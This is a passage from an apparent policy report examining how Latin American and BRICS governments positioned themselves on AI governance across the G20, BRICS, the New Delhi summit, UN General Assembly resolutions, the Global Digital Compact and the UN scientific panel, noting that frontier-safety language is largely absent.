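Finally, they encourage open-source development, in line with each country's policies. One of their reasons is safety, since outsiders can inspect and audit an open system. Neither they nor the G20 ministers in Maceió discuss how open models could make misuse easier.

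Much of the rest of the statement is about jobs, education, the environment, bias and disinformation. The leaders worry, for example, that people who rely too heavily on AI may lose some of their ability to think and make decisions. The guidelines apply only to non-military uses, so the statement does not cover autonomous weapons.

### The BRICS position on severe risk

The BRICS leaders never mention loss of control, catastrophic harm or biological and chemical weapons, and they do not ask for tests of the most capable models or for thresholds. Three passages are loosely related to these topics. The leaders want countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks", in accordance with national policies and security considerations, but do not say what the long-term risks are. They want developers to design AI systems so that people can detect and prevent misuse, such as fraud, computer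 attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. They also want humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", but as a general principle about serving the public interest, and they do not suggest that a system might escape that oversight.

The statement has a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Under a heading that calls for a "prudent approach", the leaders say that AGI should help to accelerate economic growth, especially in developing countries, and that it could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence if it is "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". They do not warn about losing control of AGI, so their stated concerns would not apply to an uncontrollable system that many countries shared.

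Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, had used nearly the same phrase in Paris. This suggests that the concern in the AGI paragraph was at least partly Brazil's own, though the evidence is weak because the phrase is common.

Six of the eleven BRICS members (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) had signed the Bletchley Declaration and so had already accepted that frontier AI might do catastrophic harm. BRICS, like the G20, decides by consensus, and it is not known whether any member proposed repeating the declaration's language on this. But Brazil, as chair, produced both groups' texts within eight months, and neither contains frontier-safety language.

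### A comparison with the Freedom Online Coalition

At about the same time, the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that promotes human rights online, issued its own declaration on AI. The coalition and BRICS have no members in common. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, a comparison for Data Privacy Brasil (Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, 2025), found that both groups want global AI governance within the UN but disagree about who should take part and what that governance is for.

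The coalition defends a multistakeholder approach that includes civil society, and bases its position on human rights. It names tools such as risk assessments and due diligence by companies, and wants the UN's human rights office involved in the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. BRICS puts sovereignty and development first. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that it does not explain how the UN should do the work. On disinformation, the coalition stresses freedom of expression, while BRICS tends to favour monitoring and correcting false content.

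The BRICS leaders insist on the "leading role of governments", yet they also promise to work closely with companies, researchers and civil society. They refer to fundamental rights and to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and they ask for independent audits to detect bias. Brazil had invited social movements to a forum during its BRICS presidency.

Rodrigues and colleagues also describe BRICS as concerned about the development of AGI. That is accurate only if the concern is about ownership. BRICS leaders did not express a fear of losing control of AGI, though a reader who saw the term in a summary could easily assume they had.

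### Lula's speech in New Delhi

Lula arrived in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 with more than a dozen ministers, according to *India AI summit* (Hallam, 2026). Before he left, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that he planned to raise false news, algorithmic discrimination and the weakening of democracy. He spoke at the summit on 19 February.

He began by saying that every major technology has a "dual nature". His examples were aviation, the use of the atom, genetic engineering and the space race, all of which can "multiply collective well-being or cast shadows upon it", as quoted in IANS's *Digital world returns to its homeland* (2026). At least two of these can cause harm on a very large scale, so the comparison could have led to frontier risk, but he went on to name other kinds of harm. According to ANBA, a Brazilian news agency that covers trade with the Arab world, he said AI can help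 industry, public services, medicine and food security, but can also fuel hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and femicide.

Lula's main theme was concentration of power. He called algorithms part of a "complex power structure" and said that AI would deepen historical inequalities unless countries acted together. He complained that a handful of conglomerates were appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without giving the countries concerned an equivalent return in value and income. The Government of Brazil's *Mission to India* (2026), an official digest of the trip, opens its account of the speech with the line "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination." It also records his warning that disinformation made with AI distorts elections and puts democracy at risk.

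Lula also raised autonomous weapons, according to Lokmat Times' *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* (2026). The BRICS leaders had excluded military uses from their guidelines, but in New Delhi Lula was speaking only for Brazil. Autonomous weapons were the most severe physical danger in his speech, and they do not depend on frontier models.

Lula asked for regulation based on rights and for clearer obligations on companies whose systems pose significant risks to those rights, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit*. He wanted these legal obligations in order to protect fundamental rights, but they could also help with frontier safety, depending on which risks the law covered.

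He then turned to who should govern AI. He mentioned the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7, and China's proposal for an international AI organisation. He told the summit, also a forum outside the UN, that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations".

The same day, he met Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. He said they discussed AI's risks, especially for girls and women, the AI bill before Brazil's Congress, and his plan to attract investment in data centres. Dias (2026) notes in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that Brazil had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. That spending is somewhat at odds with a speech about domination, although a government can reasonably buy from a company while trying to depend on it less.

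### The New Delhi Declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with the list of endorsers. Its seven "chakras", or pillars, are access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and under nearly every pillar the governments "take note of" or "recognise" a platform, a set of principles or a handbook.

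In the short security pillar, the governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" to trust and to the benefits of the technology. They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also consider it important to better understand "potential security aspects", which they do not specify. The practical measure is a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that countries can adapt.

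Such a collection could contain tests for dangerous capabilities, but the governments do not ask for any, and they name no severe harm. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The Paris statement had praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety, but the New Delhi declaration mentions no earlier summit. Modi went a little further in New Delhi and asked for safety rules that people could see and verify, according to Data Privacy Brasil.

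The UN is missing as well. The governments call instead for "international cooperation and multistakeholder engagement". They mention national sovereignty once, in the preamble, and do not refer to developing countries as a group. The comparison with the BRICS statement is stark:

| Subject | BRICS leaders, July 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The UN | At the core of AI governance | Not mentioned |
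| Who takes part | Governments lead, others contribute | Multistakeholder |
| Sovereignty | Central, including a right to write rules and build technology | Respect for national sovereignty, in one clause |
| Access | A right of all countries, with help to obtain technology and finance | Recognised as important, with a voluntary charter |
| Competition | Fair market rules and no distortions | Not mentioned |
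| Open source | Encouraged, within national policies | Useful "where appropriate" |
| Misuse | Fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime, data manipulation | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control or catastrophic harm | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Who endorsed it

The Indian ministry's list includes ten Latin American governments: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay and Peru. That is twice as many as are known to have signed in Paris. Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago also endorsed the declaration.

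Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama, Uruguay and Venezuela are not on the list. None of them seems to have explained why, and it is unclear how many attended the summit. The list has grown over time, so a missing government may simply have been slow to endorse. An early account gave 88 countries, CADE counted 91 endorsements in total, and the ministry's list now has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

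Uruguay signed in Paris under Lacalle Pou but not in New Delhi under Orsi. This could reflect a change of policy, but it could just as easily be an administrative matter, and there is no evidence either way. Argentina did not sign in either city. The United States also declined to sign in Paris, which could suggest that Milei was following Trump. But the United States signed in New Delhi, which makes that explanation much weaker, at least for Argentina's second absence.

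China also signed, the first time since Bletchley that it and the United States had both endorsed a summit text. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, read the American endorsement as a sign that the Trump administration may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI. The New Delhi text has no multilateral commitments and treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency, so it avoids much of what the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. India may well have drafted it with American objections in mind, though no available source shows who removed what.

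The range of Latin American endorsers also suggests that the text required little. Cuba and Paraguay, which rarely agree on foreign policy, both endorsed its support for skills, affordable technology and voluntary principles. Chile, still under Boric at the time, became the only government in the region to have endorsed a text at all four summits.

These signatures are not evidence of any government's view on frontier AI, because the governments did not address the subject. Brazil, Chile and Mexico also withdrew nothing they had accepted at Bletchley or Seoul.

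### Did India sideline Brazil's programme?

Dias argues that Lula went to New Delhi to defend digital sovereignty and multilateralism, and that the summit abandoned that agenda "where it mattered most". She quotes Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil who attended, as saying that Modi had spent a year on an industrial policy of minerals, chips, data centres and training that suited the United States. India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, on 20 February.

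James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, makes a similar case in *AI*, an opinion article on CircleID, a site about internet policy. He objects that the declaration contains nothing on technology transfer, on regulating the market power of large technology companies, or on stopping companies from extracting developing countries' data without compensation. He also thinks that a multistakeholder model favours whoever has the most money. His example is ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, which he believes companies gradually captured. He argues that AI would be worse because a participant without billions of dollars for computing power cannot take part as an equal.

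Görgen describes the text accurately, but he goes too far when he says that the declaration strips the UN of central responsibility for AI governance. The declaration is voluntary, so leaving out the UN did not reduce the UN's responsibility or affect the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly had established six months earlier. Brazil did lose an opportunity to have the summit support those bodies.

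Görgen is also the source of the report that Lula hesitated to sign. He writes that "it is known" that Lula was reluctant because the text mentioned neither multilateralism nor the UN, and that Brazil endorsed it at the last minute, but he cites no source. Dias repeats the claim and credits Görgen, so that article is not independent evidence. The claim is still plausible. The stated reason matches Lula's speech, and Görgen may have heard it from colleagues, since his job title belongs to a career in Brazil's federal civil service. Lula also had time to hesitate. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that on 20 February, the day after the speech, the Indian government was still describing leaders as close to a declaration.

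Lula did not confirm Görgen's account. At a press conference on 22 February he spoke at length about reforming the UN but did not mention the declaration, according to the transcript in the Government of Brazil's *President Lula's press statement and press conference in New Delhi*. Asked about his talks with Modi, he said they had avoided anything controversial: "I did not come here to discuss divergence." If he did object to the text, he was not willing to let that disturb his relations with India. Even in Görgen's account, the objection concerned the UN, and nobody has reported that Lula or any other Latin American leader complained about the missing language on severe risk.

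Every BRICS member except South Africa endorsed the New Delhi text, including Russia and China, which usually insist on the UN's role. This makes it harder to see Brazil as the only loser. All ten had called the UN central to AI governance in the Rio statement seven months earlier. Either they cared less about the point than that statement suggests, or they did not think a voluntary summit text was worth contesting. The second explanation seems more likely for Brazil, given how much of his speech Lula devoted to the UN.

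In New Delhi, Brazil also signed a digital partnership with India, the first of its kind for Brazil, according to the Government of Brazil's *President Lula's statement at the closing of the Brazil-India Business Forum* (2026). Dias reports that the partnership covers public digital infrastructure and AI development, including work on large language models, and that the two countries also agreed to cooperate on critical minerals. These agreements may be more useful than a paragraph on the UN to a government that wants to depend less on American technology. After the summit, Lula and Modi also stressed the need to reform the UN together, according to the Government of Brazil's *An encounter between India and Brazil is a meeting of superlatives* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that India had rejected multilateralism altogether, although supporting UN reform does not mean supporting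 UN authority over AI.

Data Privacy Brasil contrasted Lula's emphasis on rights with Modi's on investment, but warned against treating them as opposites, since predictable law can help companies innovate. The organisation was also disappointed by the summit. In *Global AI Governance*, written afterwards, it describes missed opportunities for the Global South and places its hopes in the UN processes.

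Its earlier article also reports that Global South advocacy groups feared a "technocratic focus on AI Safety Institutes" and technical standards was pushing rights out of the discussion, and that officials treated harms from AI as accidents instead of products of an unequal system. This complaint comes closer to resistance to frontier safety work than anything the Brazilian government is known to have said in New Delhi. It is fair if a safety institute tests for technical failures and ignores who suffers from them. But the same institute might be the only public body able to check whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the groups do not explain in their complaint who else would do that.

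Brazilian officials gave a more favourable account at a webinar that the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank, held after the summit. Beatriz Vasconcellos, a deputy secretary for digital transformation in Lula's office, said the summit had highlighted the geopolitical nature of AI. She divided AI sovereignty into control over data, operations, technology and governance, and reaffirmed Brazil's commitment to multilateralism. Luanna Roncaratti, a deputy secretary for digital government, pointed to roughly 30 cooperation agreements with other governments and institutions. The most positive claim in *AI in the Global South*, the Inter-American Dialogue's write-up of the webinar, is that the summit signalled a stronger voice for emerging economies. The Dialogue makes that claim itself, and the write-up does not quote either official on the declaration.

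The officials and the critics differ mainly in what they count as success. Dias and Görgen judged the summit by its text, while the officials talked about partnerships and the state's ability to use AI well. Vasconcellos wants officials with enough technical knowledge to "understand what is inside the black box", and Roncaratti described a framework for assessing the impact of AI in public services and classifying its risks. Both the knowledge and the framework would help Brazil notice when a system it uses is failing. Neither official is reported to have discussed testing the most capable models for severe risks.

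## The Global Digital Compact and the General Assembly's first AI resolutions

By the time Lula told the New Delhi summit that no other forum could replace the UN, the General Assembly had been adopting texts on AI for almost two years. In 2024 it adopted a resolution drafted by the United States, another drafted by China, and the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy with a section on AI.

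The Compact and the two AI resolutions all passed by consensus, so it is hard to tell what individual governments thought of them. But a government can ask to be listed as a sponsor of a draft, which is more deliberate than staying silent. Of the 20 Latin American states, 17 sponsored at least one of the two resolutions.

### The American resolution of March

Resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is mostly about development and covers only non-military AI. The Assembly resolves to bridge digital divides between and within countries. It calls on governments to help developing countries with infrastructure, expertise, data, computing power and financing, but does not specify amounts. It also calls for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase the G20 ministers also used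 in Maceió six months later.

In the firmest paragraph, which is on human rights, the Assembly calls on states to avoid or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

On safety, the Assembly encourages governments to have risks identified, tested and reduced before anyone deploys a system. It also wants users and outsiders to be able to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents, and asks for more investment in security. In the preamble, it warns that improper or malicious use of AI could increase the risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

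That is the closest either resolution comes to frontier-safety language, which it only loosely resembles. The requests for testing apply to all kinds of AI systems, and "advanced" systems are mentioned only once, in a clause on sharing information. The Assembly does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, and does not ask for thresholds.

The American ambassador used stronger words when she introduced the draft. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, she noted "many existential challenges" and said that the world must govern AI "rather than have it govern us". But her example was the effect of AI-generated content on elections, so she may not have meant a threat to human survival.

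Munoz Tellez (2024) objected that the Assembly had recognised some of the risks "though not sufficiently", and wrote that the risks of very capable systems able to take control were hard even to conceive. Her commentary, *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, was written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries in Geneva. It does not represent the position of any Latin American government, but it shows that concern about loss of control is not confined to rich countries.

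### Mexico's objections

Mexico joined the consensus without sponsoring the resolution, and its delegation was unable to state its reservations. In *Carta de fecha 22 de marzo de 2024 dirigida al Secretario General*, the Mexican ambassador, Vasconcelos (2024), protested that the Assembly's president had let only the draft's author speak, although Mexico had asked for the floor in time. He attached the statement his delegation would have made.

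In the statement, Mexico welcomes the resolution's commitments on digital divides and on help for developing countries, and says they are why it joined the consensus. It regrets that the text does not use stronger language on human rights or refer more explicitly to how international law applies to AI. It treats AI as part of a wider discussion of rapid technological change. It also insists that the resolution must not limit the Global Digital Compact, which should "go beyond principles" and contain concrete commitments and actions.

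The complaint about human rights seems a little harsh given the paragraph on systems that cannot comply with the law. The point about international law is better founded, because the Assembly mentions that law repeatedly and reaffirms it in general terms but does not set out how existing rules apply to AI. A joint statement by civil society organisations, Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*, was more favourable. It welcomed the resolution partly because it helps when states clarify how international law applies to new technologies.

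Mexico's own requests included nothing on frontier risk. Two months later it signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which describes loss of control in detail, so it evidently had no objection to that language.

Because of the president's decision, the other Latin American governments could not explain their positions in the hall that day, so their silence is not evidence of full agreement.

### The Chinese resolution of July

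On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the American resolution was more general and China's focused on capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

The Assembly stresses the importance of "adequate public and private financing" and encourages richer countries to provide more training, technical assistance, joint research and technology transfer, again on mutually agreed terms. It wants developing countries to take part in international discussions of AI governance. It asks the Secretary-General for a report on the difficulties they face, to be written "within existing resources", meaning without new funding.

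Two passages were more contentious than they look. The Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. ABC News reports that Fu strongly criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, which suggests that China had such restrictions in mind. The Assembly also supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but only in international development cooperation, which is much narrower than the role in AI governance that BRICS leaders demanded a year later.

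The resolution gives less space to risk than the March one. The Assembly says that malicious or improper use of AI could pose "potential risks and challenges", but does not list them. However, the resolution treats open-source models more carefully than the later G20 and BRICS texts that Brazil oversaw. The Assembly notes the models' potential risks as well as their benefits, and encourages governments to weigh both.

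### Who sponsored which text

UN General Assembly records list 12 Latin American sponsors for the American draft and 12 for the Chinese draft, but the two lists differ.

| Sponsored | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both drafts | Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Peru, Uruguay |
| Only the American draft | Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Haiti, Paraguay |
| Only the Chinese draft | Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Panama, Venezuela |
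| Neither | El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico |

Argentina, Brazil, Chile, the Dominican Republic and Peru were among the original sponsors of the American draft, while Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those of the Chinese one. The other Latin American sponsors added their names later. The largest group sponsored both drafts, and the United States and China sponsored each other's, so the apparent division along familiar political lines is weak.

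For that reason, loyalty to Washington does not explain why five governments supported only the American draft. Guatemala, Haiti and Paraguay recognise Taiwan instead of the government in Beijing, which gave them a reason unrelated to AI not to support the Chinese draft. Argentina and Costa Rica had no such reason, and neither is known to have explained its choice.

Brazil's position was slightly more detached than the table suggests. It was an original sponsor of the American draft but is missing from a statement that the United States issued with 54 other sponsors before the adoption. The *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), names Argentina, Chile, the Dominican Republic and Peru. Brazil may have preferred not to join an American-led statement or may have confirmed too late.

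### How governments negotiated the Compact

The Compact took much longer than either resolution. The Secretary-General proposed it in 2021, and the Assembly's president appointed Sweden and Zambia to lead the negotiations. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a presentation to the UN's commission on science and technology, reports 15 meetings and thematic discussions with over 5,000 participants since February 2023, in addition to regional consultations. An open call for contributions in April 2023 drew more than 400.

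Sweden and Zambia circulated the first full text of the Compact, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024. According to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024), governments were to begin reviewing it on 12 April and continue in early May, with a separate meeting for companies, researchers and civil society. The plan was to annex the Compact to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on peace, development and UN reform, at a summit in September. Because of this link, a government unhappy with the Pact could later reject the Compact along with it.

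The compact's zero draft proposed an international scientific panel on AI, an annual global dialogue on AI governance and an office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate digital policy, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. ICT4Peace (2024), a Geneva foundation, reported that the draft also proposed a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. The foundation doubted whether such proposals would meet expectations and wanted to make more use of existing UN processes.

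Governments were also divided over new institutions. Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024) reports that some countries of the Global North preferred to strengthen existing bodies and avoid duplication, while Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, asked for more ambition. The case for new bodies was stronger for AI than for most digital subjects because the UN had no scientific panel on it. A commentary published by the South Centre (2024) called the proposed panel timely and described it as a global early warning system for AI developments. Such a panel could help with frontier risk if its members chose to study it.

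A revised draft followed on 15 May. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) reports that the dialogue had become an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", that the panel would also cover other emerging technologies, and that an intergovernmental process would work towards a framework for data governance. Sweden and Zambia had removed a commitment to "data free flow with trust", a concept Japan had promoted for moving data across borders with safeguards.

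### What the Compact says about AI

The Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. In its section on AI, governments committed to creating a scientific panel within the UN to assess AI's effects, risks and opportunities, and to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to governments and others. They left the terms of reference for both to later negotiations, which ended in August 2025.

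The remaining provisions are more modest. In the final text, as reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, governments ask standards bodies to work together on AI standards that "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". They promise to promote AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity, and they encourage partnerships on capacity-building. They also ask the Secretary-General to develop voluntary funding options.

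The Compact's section on AI contains no language on frontier safety. The panel can examine catastrophic risks as part of its risk assessments, and the dialogue can discuss them, but the governments did not require the panel or the dialogue to do so.

### What became of the region's requests

We found no written input to the Compact from Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, or the G77 and China. The open call drew more than 400 contributions, so some of these governments probably sent one, and we can't assume that they ignored frontier risk. We can only infer their requests from the resolutions they sponsored. Mexico's requests are clearer because its letter of March 2024 set out what it wanted from the Compact.

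Mexico had asked for concrete commitments, and the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), published eleven days after the resolution, contained many. Governments would commit to connecting the remaining 2.6 billion people to the internet and to meeting targets on digital skills and school connections by 2030. They would also "apply international human rights law" to the design, use and regulation of digital technologies, which addressed Mexico's other main complaint. The final text keeps the commitment to human rights law and still attaches actions to each objective. The panel and the dialogue are among the most concrete commitments the UN has made on AI.

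This was a good result for Mexico, but Mexico did not necessarily bring it about. Sweden and Zambia had consulted governments on the Compact's structure during March, and the draft must have been nearly finished when Vasconcelos wrote. Many other governments also wanted more than principles.

The demand for finance was less successful. The zero draft proposed a dedicated fund. In July, the 12 Latin American sponsors of the Chinese resolution supported more financing for capacity-building, partly through "voluntary cooperative initiatives". By September, a request for voluntary financing options had replaced the proposed fund, which kept the subject under discussion but did not require any government to contribute.

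The language on technology transfer was similarly weakened. The zero draft committed to promoting transfer initiatives with no condition attached, although another paragraph referred to "voluntary" transfer on mutually agreed terms. According to Digital Watch, the May revision consistently referred to mutually agreed terms. Most of the region's governments were in a poor position to object, because they had sponsored at least one resolution with the same condition.

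The Compact kept the Assembly's wording on languages almost unchanged. In March the Assembly had encouraged AI systems that "advance, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity", and the Compact repeats the phrase. This suits countries that want models to work well in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, though there is no evidence that a Latin American delegation wrote it. Unlike a fund, the wording also cost richer countries little to accept.

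### Argentina dissociates itself

Argentina announced on the day of adoption that it was dissociating itself from the Pact for the Future. El Cronista's *Argentina sin Agenda 2045 de la ONU* (2024) reports that President Milei publicised the decision on X.

The UN confirmed to the fact-checking organisation Chequeado that all members, including Argentina, had adopted the Pact. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024) explains that a country dissociates itself afterwards, in its own statement, and that this has no immediate legal consequences because the Pact is not binding. Some accounts instead describe Argentina's dissociation as a vote against the Pact, including Buenos Aires Times' *‘Totalitarian’: Argentina votes against UN ‘Pact for the Future’* (2024), which says that Argentina was one of seven countries to vote no. Chequeado is the more reliable source because it checked with the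 UN. The seven votes may come from a dispute over an amendment that failed before the adoption.

Argentina's foreign minister, Diana Mondino, gave the official reasons in her speech to the summit. According to the Foreign Ministry's *UN General Assembly* (2024), she said that many points of the Pact and its annexes met with objections or were a step backwards for Argentina's new agenda. She said that work on the documents had begun in 2022 under another administration, that Milei's government had found the negotiations well advanced, and that its proposals were "not always" taken into account. She argued that economic freedom, trade and respect for private property were better ways to end hunger and achieve development, and that each state had the right to interpret and carry out such non-binding agendas in its own way.

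Because the Compact is one of the annexes, the dissociation very probably covers it, and the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024), at a Jesuit university in Brazil, reported that it did. But nothing in the ministry's account of the speech concerns AI, the scientific panel or the dialogue. A text introduced in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2024) lists more complaints about the Pact, including the UN's 2030 Agenda for development, gender quotas, indigenous land rights and abortion. The legislators' views may not be the government's, but they suggest that the dispute was mainly about subjects other than AI.

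Argentina's record earlier that year supports this reading. In March 2024, six months before the dissociation, Milei's government was an original sponsor of the American resolution and joined the statement promoting it. In that resolution, the Assembly repeatedly endorses the 2030 Agenda, asks for help for developing countries and encourages testing before deployment. Mondino cited the Assembly's resolution on the 2030 Agenda to defend each state's freedom to interpret such texts. Milei's government could therefore accept a UN text on AI, at least when the United States had drafted it.

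So Argentina's dissociation is good evidence that it rejected the package, but only weak evidence that it opposed the Compact's AI provisions. It is even weaker evidence of Argentina's position on frontier risk, which neither the Compact's AI section nor Mondino's published remarks addressed.

Venezuela objected for different reasons. Its foreign minister, Yván Gil, condemned unilateral sanctions and called the failure to pass his group's amendment a sign of false multilateralism, according to the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos. He also accused others of a double standard in applying the UN Charter's principles. Argentina wanted more freedom from the UN's agenda, while Venezuela wanted stronger protection against other states, but both countries' reported objections concerned sovereignty and had little to do with AI.

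## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI but did not decide how they would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on those details, which the General Assembly settled on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. Latin American governments have been more prominent in these two bodies than at any of the AI summits. El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, and Uruguay spoke there for the G77 and China. But Paraguay was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members.

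### What the Assembly set up

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs if they see a need. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe a problem and the evidence on possible remedies but cannot tell governments which one to choose.

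The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. He must balance expertise, discipline, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. This rule matters to Latin America, which has few leading AI laboratories, because it stops American and Chinese researchers from filling most of the seats. Candidates must also disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

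The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. The Assembly gave it seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in capacity;
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance;
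- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight";
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Severe risk from frontier AI could come up under the first or sixth topic the General Assembly set for the Dialogue, but the Assembly did not name it. The Dialogue makes no binding rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, summarize the discussion.

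The second Dialogue could matter more. Its co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which starts in September 2027. Governments may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their current form.

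The Assembly provided no new money for the panel or the Dialogue. The UN Secretariat supports both from existing resources, and the Assembly encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for example by paying travel costs for delegates from developing countries.

### Costa Rica's part in the negotiations

As co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain consulted the other governments and revised the draft until none was prepared to block it. They had reached a fourth revision by mid-July 2025. Facilitators are supposed to keep their own preferences out of the text, so its wording is poor evidence of the Costa Rican government's views on AI risk. But Rodrigo Chaves's government put considerable diplomatic effort into giving the UN a role in AI.

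A change between drafts limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. In a June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the preamble applied that limit only to the Compact's own commitments. The United Nations draft of 17 July, under the same title, extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept that wording. It is unclear who asked for the change.

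The panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, the AI danger on which Costa Rica had done the most to organise the region. It can presumably still study how a civilian model might help an amateur make a pathogen, or how an AI system might evade its operators, since neither is a military use.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but support for it was less solid than that suggested. At the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on an unrelated text but let the AI resolution pass, and less than six months later it objected strongly to the panel. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), had taken the consensus as a sign of broad international support.

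No Latin American government is known to have spoken on the AI text that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports statements on it by Iraq, for the G77 and China, and by Denmark, for the European Union. Iraq's delegate said the group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations should not be mistaken for a compromise on its core priorities, notably capacity-building. Iraq was speaking for every Latin American government except Mexico's, but as a group rather than individually. Neither delegate is reported to have mentioned severe risk.

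### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly would normally have appointed the panel's members without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments.

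Uruguay answered the American objection on behalf of the developing countries. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), its delegate supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter". She said developing countries should be able to use the panel's guidance to manage risks, close gaps in capacity and foster "technological autonomy". She also asked for affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. The group wants the panel to assess risks, but the delegate did not specify which ones.

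Paraguay belongs to the G77, so Uruguay was formally speaking for Paraguay too when it expressed regret over the vote. A group statement does not necessarily reflect the considered view of every member.

Paraguay does not seem to have explained its vote. The obvious guess is loyalty to Washington, since Peña's government has mostly aligned itself with the Trump administration. It may also share the American view that the UN should have less to do with AI. That would fit its vote against the Russian draft on AI governance, although it had let the resolution creating the panel pass in August. Or it may have objected to someone on the list. Ukraine abstained for that reason, believing that an expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Nothing connects Paraguay's vote with a position on frontier risk.

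The UN's account of the meeting does not list the countries that voted yes. Because it does name all the others, every Latin American government except Paraguay's must have either voted in favour or not voted, as 72 of the 193 members did not. Four of them spoke in support of the panel or had someone speak for them, so they very probably voted yes:

- Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China.
- Mexico praised the "solid balance" of disciplines and regions on the list and regretted the vote.
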